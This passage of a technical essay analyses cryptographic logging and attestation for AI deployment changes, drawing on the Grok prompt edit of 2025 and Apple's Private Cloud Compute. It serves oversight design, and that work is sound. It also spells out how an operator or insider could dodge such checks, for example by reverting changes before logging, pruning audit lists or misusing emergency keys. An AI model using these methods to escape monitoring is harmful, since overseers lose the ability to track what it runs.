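strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%.

Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger level partly by research progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had sharpened its levels. Across all the accounts, 70% of weakened commitments went unidentified on the strict count, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

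The lenient rate is the more reliable of the two. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no second person coded independently. When two other models recoded a sample, they agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether an account pointed to a change at all, but only 76% of the time on whether it did so fully, partly or not at all. Zhu doesn't infer that the companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual commitments that changed.

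The study covers policy documents, not prompts and filters, so its percentages don't apply to configuration changes. But these companies were describing changes to public texts, whose versions anyone could compare. It seems optimistic to expect fuller descriptions of changes to secret texts.

A redline, or marked-up copy of the document, solved part of the problem. In one small Anthropic revision with five material changes, the redline marked all five, while the two written summaries left two unidentified on the strict count. The paired commitments in record 118 work somewhat like a redline for a configuration. They show that the prompt and the filter changed, whatever the operator writes in the label field, but not whether the filter became looser or stricter.

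### Making a false label harder to give

The simplest remedy is a rulebook that the operator commits to in advance, which is why record 118 contains its digest. This works best when the rules are mechanical. If a public rulebook classifies every filter change as safety-relevant, anyone can compare the two filter commitments and see that a "routine" label breaks the rule. If the test is instead "significant effects on user safety", the operator can defend almost any label. However, mechanical rules produce more false alarms, and users who see "safety-relevant" every other day will stop reading the notices.

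Software could also assign the label. The operator would put a classification program in an enclave, where it would run the old and new configurations on the same requests and apply a fixed threshold. The hardware report would show that this program, and not an employee under pressure, produced the label.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, supplies a statistical method that would suit the filter. An old and a new filter that reach the same decision on a request are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can change the error rate. If ρ is the share of requests on which they disagree and B is the cost of the worst mistake, the average cost of mistakes can change by at most

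B × ρ.

If every mistake counts as 1 and the filters disagree on 0.4% of requests, the new filter's error rate can be at most 0.4 percentage points higher than the old one's. If the rules allow an increase of one percentage point, the program can certify the change once it has seen enough traffic, without anyone judging any requests. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When people had to judge some cases, the method typically needed 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 for ordinary random sampling.

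A small average can still include serious harm. At ten million requests a day, 0.4% is 40,000 requests, and since the operator loosened the filter, most of them would be requests it used to block. If the rulebook counts releasing a dangerous answer as 100 ordinary mistakes, the bound becomes 100 × 0.004 = 0.4, far above a tolerance of 0.01, and people have to examine a sample of the disagreements. The guarantee also doesn't extend to open-ended chat, so it would cover the filter but not the new prompt. As with outside tests, an auditor should supply some of the requests in secret.

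A second signature means that someone else judges the change before it goes live. Srivastava's scale of independence helps decide whose signature counts. Its four levels, from least to most independent, are the team that built the system, a separate team under the same managers, a unit with its own reporting line, and an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. An auditor who fears losing the contract after an unwelcome verdict does not reach the top level.

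The auditor should sign their own label instead of approving the operator's. If the operator writes "routine" and the auditor writes "safety-relevant", the log keeps both. In the GPT-4o case, such a rule might have put the testers' unease on record before the release, even if OpenAI had still gone ahead. But an auditor can't review every prompt edit in time, and an emergency repair can't wait for a review. It would make sense to require the auditor's signature for new weights and planned filter changes, and to allow a day or two to add it after an emergency.

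Reviewers can also check labels later, when the operator opens its commitments, and they don't need to examine every record. Suppose an operator files 300 "routine" records in a year and six of them should have had the other label. If a regulator examines 30 records at random, it has a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. If it examines 100, the chance is 91%. The operator mustn't be able to predict the selection, so the regulator could derive it from a public random number published after the year ends.

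Later reviewers know the effects of a change, which helps them judge its label but can also make them unfair, because the warning signs seem obvious to someone who has read about the harm. The bundle should therefore include a commitment to the test results that the operator had when it chose the label. A wrong label was probably an honest mistake if those results were good, but the operator has more to explain if they showed a sharp fall in refusals.

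### The use of a false label

Ferrario and Hatherley apply their rule to a case where an update falls below the threshold and the company tells nobody. In their view, the company then "bears documented responsibility for that classification", and reviewers can return to it later. A signed label likewise documents the operator's responsibility. Without one, an operator whose filter caused harm in April could claim in June that it had always regarded the change as serious and had watched it closely. If it had signed a "routine" label on 3 March, it would have to explain that judgment, and reviewers could use the approvers' keys to identify whom to ask.

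Several false labels can also together provide evidence that one alone does not. A single change mislabeled "routine" looks like an accident, but if reviewers find nine in a year, all on changes that loosened a filter and none on changes that tightened one, the operator will find it hard to blame chance. Zhu's comparison of weakened and strengthened commitments relies on the same kind of pattern, and a regulator could repeat it with change labels once operators had filed enough of them.

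But the evidence helps only if somebody discovers what the change did. If nobody investigates a change falsely labelled "routine", the operator faces no consequences, and the label makes an investigation less likely. The record also comes too late to help the person who followed bad medication advice on 4 March. An operator might decide that an occasional fine for mislabelling is cheaper than repeating its safety tests.

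Strict penalties could lead operators to label every change "safety-relevant" so that nobody can accuse them of hiding one. A rulebook can discourage this by requiring extra work for each change with that label, such as publishing a short explanation or repeating the relevant tests within a week.

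## Whether every change is logged and the logged configuration is the one in use

The case for relying on a signed log is weakest when the operator files no record of a change, because reviewers can correct a label only if there is a record. Suppose the operator changed the assistant's routing on 5 March without filing a record, then filed record 119 for an unrelated change on 9 March. The operator may have signed nothing false, whereas signing a false label would have left lasting evidence against it.

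### Deleted records and missing ones

Sequence numbers and digests link each record to the one before it, so if record 118 is deleted, record 119 still points to it and exposes the deletion. The chain cannot reveal a change that the operator never recorded.

If the operator changes the routing on 5 March and changes it back on 8 March without logging either change, the log contains the same bytes as it would if the routing had never changed. No calculation on the log can therefore tell the two cases apart.

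This argument holds only if the operator has reversed the change. If the new routing is still running on 9 March, the operator has to put an old routing commitment into record 119. The true one won't match record 118, which exposes the gap. If the operator copies the commitment from record 118 instead, it signs a false statement, and it has to sign another with every later record. A regulator could therefore require a daily record of all eight commitments, even when nothing has changed. Any unrecorded change that lasted more than a day would then force the operator to sign something false.

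Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, states a completeness rule precisely enough to show where it stops. This Internet-Draft sets out how an AI system could log its refusals, after the Grok images of early 2026 left outsiders unable to check whether xAI's safeguards had refused anything. The system records an "attempt" when a request arrives, before any safety check, and then exactly one outcome. An auditor checks that

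attempts = refusals + generations + errors.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests but logs only 990 attempts, with 40 refusals, 945 generations and 5 errors. The logged attempts equal the logged outcomes, so the equation balances even though ten requests are missing. The auditor would notice if the system logged all 1,000 attempts but only 990 outcomes. Kamimura acknowledges that the rule can't detect a system that bypasses logging, and leaves that problem to outside measures such as hardware attestation. In the draft's basic version, the operator registers events once a day, so it has hours to remove an attempt and its outcome.

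An operator could apply the same rule to configuration changes by filing one record when starting a change and another when finishing or withdrawing it. Auditors would then notice abandoned changes, but not changes the operator never opened a record for.

Measuring a log's completeness requires a separate list of what it should contain. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten scenarios, each of which declared in advance the kinds of evidence expected. The system recorded every expected call to a model or external tool, but its overall completeness score was only 0.652 because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

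### Grok's prompt on 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the bot then brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and how much a baseball player had earned.

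xAI responded the next day with a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. It described an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't name anyone or explain how the change had got past the reviewers.

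Three designs might have produced a different result. xAI isn't known to have used any of them, so their effects here can only be inferred.

If the review software had signed and logged a record each time a reviewer approved a prompt, an edit that bypassed review would have left no record. The log would have shown no change on 14 May, and after xAI restored the old prompt, the next record would have fitted the chain without a visible gap. People who had seen the strange replies could have pointed out that no approved change explained them. That would have been consistent with xAI's account, but also with a manager ordering the edit and telling staff to keep it out of the log.

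In a stricter design, the server checks every configuration before loading it and refuses any that lacks a valid signature or a log receipt. If someone can only edit the stored prompt, the server will refuse the edited version. If they can also use the signing keys, the server will load it, but the change will leave a public record with a time and key identifiers. Only someone who can replace the serving software can remove the check without leaving a trace.

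CORDE has a feature that would make the check harder to remove. Its log service holds the key to users' saved conversations, and Shiina and colleagues designed it to release that key only to servers that have the approved measurement and use the same log. An operator could encrypt its model weights in a similar way, so that an employee who removed the check from a server couldn't run the model on it. This wouldn't stop the operator itself, which presumably keeps other copies of the weights.

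In the third design, the user's software (the client) asks for the server's measurement and refuses to use the server if that measurement isn't in a public log. Replacing the serving software doesn't get around this check, because the replacement has a different measurement.

| What the person could do | Review process writes the record | Server checks before loading | Client checks the public log |
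|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt without review | Prompt goes live, no record | Server rejects the prompt | Client refuses the server, if the measurement covers the prompt |
| Also sign and log a configuration | Prompt goes live, no record unless the person files one | Prompt goes live, with a public record | Prompt goes live, with a public record |
| Also replace the serving software | Prompt goes live, no record | Prompt goes live, no record | Client refuses the server unless the person logs the new measurement |

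The client check looks best in the table but would have been hard to apply to Grok. Grok answered in public posts, so readers' phones received a post from X and presumably never connected to the server that ran the model. The software that connected to that server belonged to X, which xAI owned by then. A check by that software might have stopped a rogue employee, but xAI would have been checking its own server, and readers would still have had to trust the company.

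### How Apple's devices refuse unlogged servers

A client check gives users more protection when it runs on a device in their hands. Apple uses one in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's phone or computer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of all the software in a release in an append-only log.
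2. When a device needs help with a request, a load balancer suggests a small group of servers.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and its hardware report.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can decrypt it.

An unlogged server that received the request would have only ciphertext. This is safer than a warning, which users could click away.

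The server hardware accepts only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while the server is running. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools, so that its engineers can't get around the protections even during an outage.

Apple tries to prevent anyone from sending a particular user to a special server. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and the load balancer gets no information that identifies the user. This matters for completeness as well as privacy, because an operator that can't recognise an auditor can't reserve a clean configuration for them.

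Outsiders can examine much of this using the tools and source code offered in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. The tools let them check the log's consistency and run each release on a Mac, and the source code is for the program that enforces the log rule on users' devices. Apple pays up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a server.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the Google version would reach the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so for a time the two implementations offered different levels of protection. The Google version responds to a criticism in Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), which warned that users would get only limited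 guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. On Google's servers, the software attestation for any component that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors.

### What the client check leaves uncovered

Checking that a release is logged doesn't show what the release does. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* using a small model of PCC that they built. They logged two versions of a program that processes photographs. Both versions passed the client's checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per image, enough to reconstruct the 64 × 64-pixel picture it had processed. The client refused a server that they had removed from the log. It behaved as designed throughout, and the experiment is not evidence that Apple keeps such data.

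The measurements of old releases stay in the log permanently. If the client only checks that a measurement is in the log, the operator can go back to an old prompt without telling anyone. The client therefore also needs a list of currently valid releases.

Some settings can change without a new release. Apple's security guide has a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts, according to the table of contents reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published terms. An operator that copied this design would have to decide whether its system prompt belonged to the logged release or to these assets. If it put the prompt in the assets and didn't log them separately, the 3 March change would go live without a new log entry. The phone's request also specifies the desired model and inference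 settings, and the server's measurement doesn't cover that part of the configuration.

Apple promises to release each version's software within 90 days of logging it or when relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers might therefore be unable to inspect a short-lived version until after Apple had withdrawn it, although its measurement would have been public throughout.

Even then, they can't rebuild the software from its source and compare the results. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the client software and tested how the servers handled access tokens. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. They could also blank out the signature on another token and still get an answer, although Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature. These faults show that published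 source code doesn't reliably indicate what a server does, though they don't break the log rule.

Their tests also show how hard it is to tell when a model has changed. Apple announced a new model in January 2026, but PCC served the same model in all their experiments from December 2025 to early March. Without those tests, an outsider might have assumed that PCC switched models when Apple made the announcement.

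A refusal can also look like an ordinary fault. When Dittmar and colleagues forced a device to use an expired token, it displayed only a message that the service was unavailable. A client that rejects an unlogged server should tell the user why and report the measurement to someone who will investigate. Otherwise, users will blame the network and try again.

### Naming the record in every answer

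Alternatively, the server can sign each answer together with the digest of the current configuration record, so an answer from 4 March can be traced to record 118. Anyone with a copy of the answer can look up the record, even if they never contacted the server. Readers of Grok's posts could have checked more if every post had carried such a signature.

Like the hardware receipts, these signatures could expose a server that still ran the old configuration after the operator had declared the rollout complete.

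The result depends on how the server gets the digest it signs. If Grok's server had copied the digest from a list of approved releases, it would have kept naming the old record while using the new prompt. If it had computed a commitment from the text it was about to give the model, it would have found a mismatch. Outsiders can't tell which method a server uses unless an enclave reports the server's software or a FlashProve-style proof covers the calculation.

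The server also has to show that the record is still current, which an inclusion proof doesn't establish. The log keeper could solve this by maintaining a second structure that gives the latest record for each service. Apple uses a similar structure, a log-backed map, to check users' keys in iMessage.

In storage and bandwidth, this costs little. A signature of 64 bytes and digests of the request, the answer and the record add up to 160 bytes, or 1.6 gigabytes a day for ten million answers. Most of the difficulties that Guan works through in AEX, which ties answers to requests but not to configurations, arise elsewhere:

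- Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, but the final signature arrives with the last piece. AEX allows interim signatures along the way, though not if another service rewrites the answer in transit.
- If a gateway changes some fields of a request, the user's software has to leave those fields out of the check or trust the gateway's receipt.
- A service could simply stop attaching signatures. AEX lets users mark them as required, so that a service that can't supply one should return an error.

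Signing answers also reduces privacy, because anyone who leaks or steals a signed answer can prove that it is genuine. If answers name their configuration, they also reveal which users are in a test, and the operator may want to keep that from competitors.

### Tests, regions and emergency repairs

Identifying "the current record" is simple only if everyone gets the same configuration, but an operator may test a prompt on a few accounts or use a stricter filter in one country. PCC runs on two kinds of hardware, so a client has to accept measurements from both.

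The operator can deal with this by adding a deployment table to the bundle. If it had begun the 3 March change as a test outside Europe, the table might look like this:

| Region | Configuration | Share of accounts | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Record 117 | 100% | None |
| Elsewhere | Record 117 | 99% | 10 March |
| Elsewhere | Record 118 | 1% | 10 March |

The shares in each region have to add up to 100%, so the operator can't leave out a group of users without signing a false total. The operator can keep the rule that assigns accounts to the test private by publishing only a cryptographic commitment to it, and can reveal the rule to an auditor.

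Signed answers would let outsiders check the shares. In a random sample of 1,000 accounts outside Europe, about ten should be on record 118, with a typical chance variation of about three. If 50 were on it, the operator would have understated the size of the test.

Listing every combination of test versions soon becomes impractical. An operator that runs ten independent tests, each with two versions, has 2^10 = 1,024 configurations in use. It makes more sense to record the ten tests and label each answer with the version the user got in each test. Text that differs for every user, such as saved preferences, shouldn't need a new record each time either, because the operator can commit to the rule its software uses to insert it.

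The start and finish records described earlier would be useful for tests. If the operator starts a two-week test and files no finish record, anyone can see that the test is overdue, including the operator's own staff, who may have forgotten about it.

A server that rejects unlogged configurations will also reject an urgent repair if the log is down. CORDE has the same weakness by design, because it withholds disclosures when its log fails. If an assistant is giving dangerous medical advice, waiting for the log to recover may be worse than leaving the log incomplete.

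The operator can prepare by registering fallback configurations in advance, such as last month's prompt or a filter that blocks all questions about doses. Switching to one of these needs no new configuration record, and the operator can log the switch when the log comes back. For unforeseen repairs, the server could accept a configuration with two emergency signatures and no receipt, then return to the last logged configuration if no receipt arrives within a set number of answers, say 100,000. The limit should count answers rather than time because an operator that controls the machine may also control its clock. But an insider who gets both keys could use this exception to run an unlogged configuration. Apple decided against any such emergency access in PCC.

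### Checking the log against records kept elsewhere

Operators that don't enforce any of these checks still leave traces outside the log. A cloud provider may keep records of the software that the operator's servers downloaded, and an independent verifier may have archived the servers' hardware reports. An auditor can pick changes at random from these records and check whether each one is in the public log.

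If a share *u* of all changes is unlogged, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* random draws is

1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*.

If 5% of changes are unlogged, the chance that 59 random draws include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. This formula assumes a very large number of changes. If the operator made 300 changes in the year and left 15 out of the log, drawing 59 different changes would give nearly a 97% chance of including at least one unlogged change.

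If all 59 changes are in the log, the auditor can be fairly confident that the operator logs at least 95% of its changes. But if one change among 300 is unlogged, a sample of 59 has only a 20% chance of including it, because 59 is about a fifth of 300. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would have to examine 285 of the 300. Sampling is good at exposing an operator that routinely skips the log, but it would probably miss a single edit like the one to Grok's prompt.

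The calculation fails if the operator also controls the records that the auditor draws from. An operator that wants to hide a change can delete it from both lists. Every change the auditor draws is then in the log, so *u* is zero for that list and the chance of detection is zero even if the auditor examines the whole list. If the operator has only partial control and keeps four out of five unlogged changes off the second list, the chance of finding one in 59 draws falls from 95% to about 46%.

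The auditor has to ask who creates the change records and at what point. A list that the operator exports from its own deployment software offers little protection, even if another company stores the file. A cloud provider's download records are better, but they would not include a prompt that the server reads from the operator's own database. If the operator bundles 20 edits into one deployment, the auditor may count them as a single change.

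An auditor can check the service at random times instead of relying on a list of changes. The auditor connects like any other user, obtains a hardware report or a signed answer backed by one, and compares it with the log. If an unrecorded configuration ran on every server for four days, one check a day at a random time would be certain to catch it. If it ran for three hours on a single day, the daily check would have a one in eight chance of catching it, but hourly checks would be certain to.

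Apple's anonymous routing would make it harder for an operator to recognise such checks, although Dittmar and colleagues found that the server handling a request receives enough token data to link requests from the same device. If only 1% of the servers run the unrecorded configuration, even hourly checks have only about a 52% chance of reaching one of them within three days.
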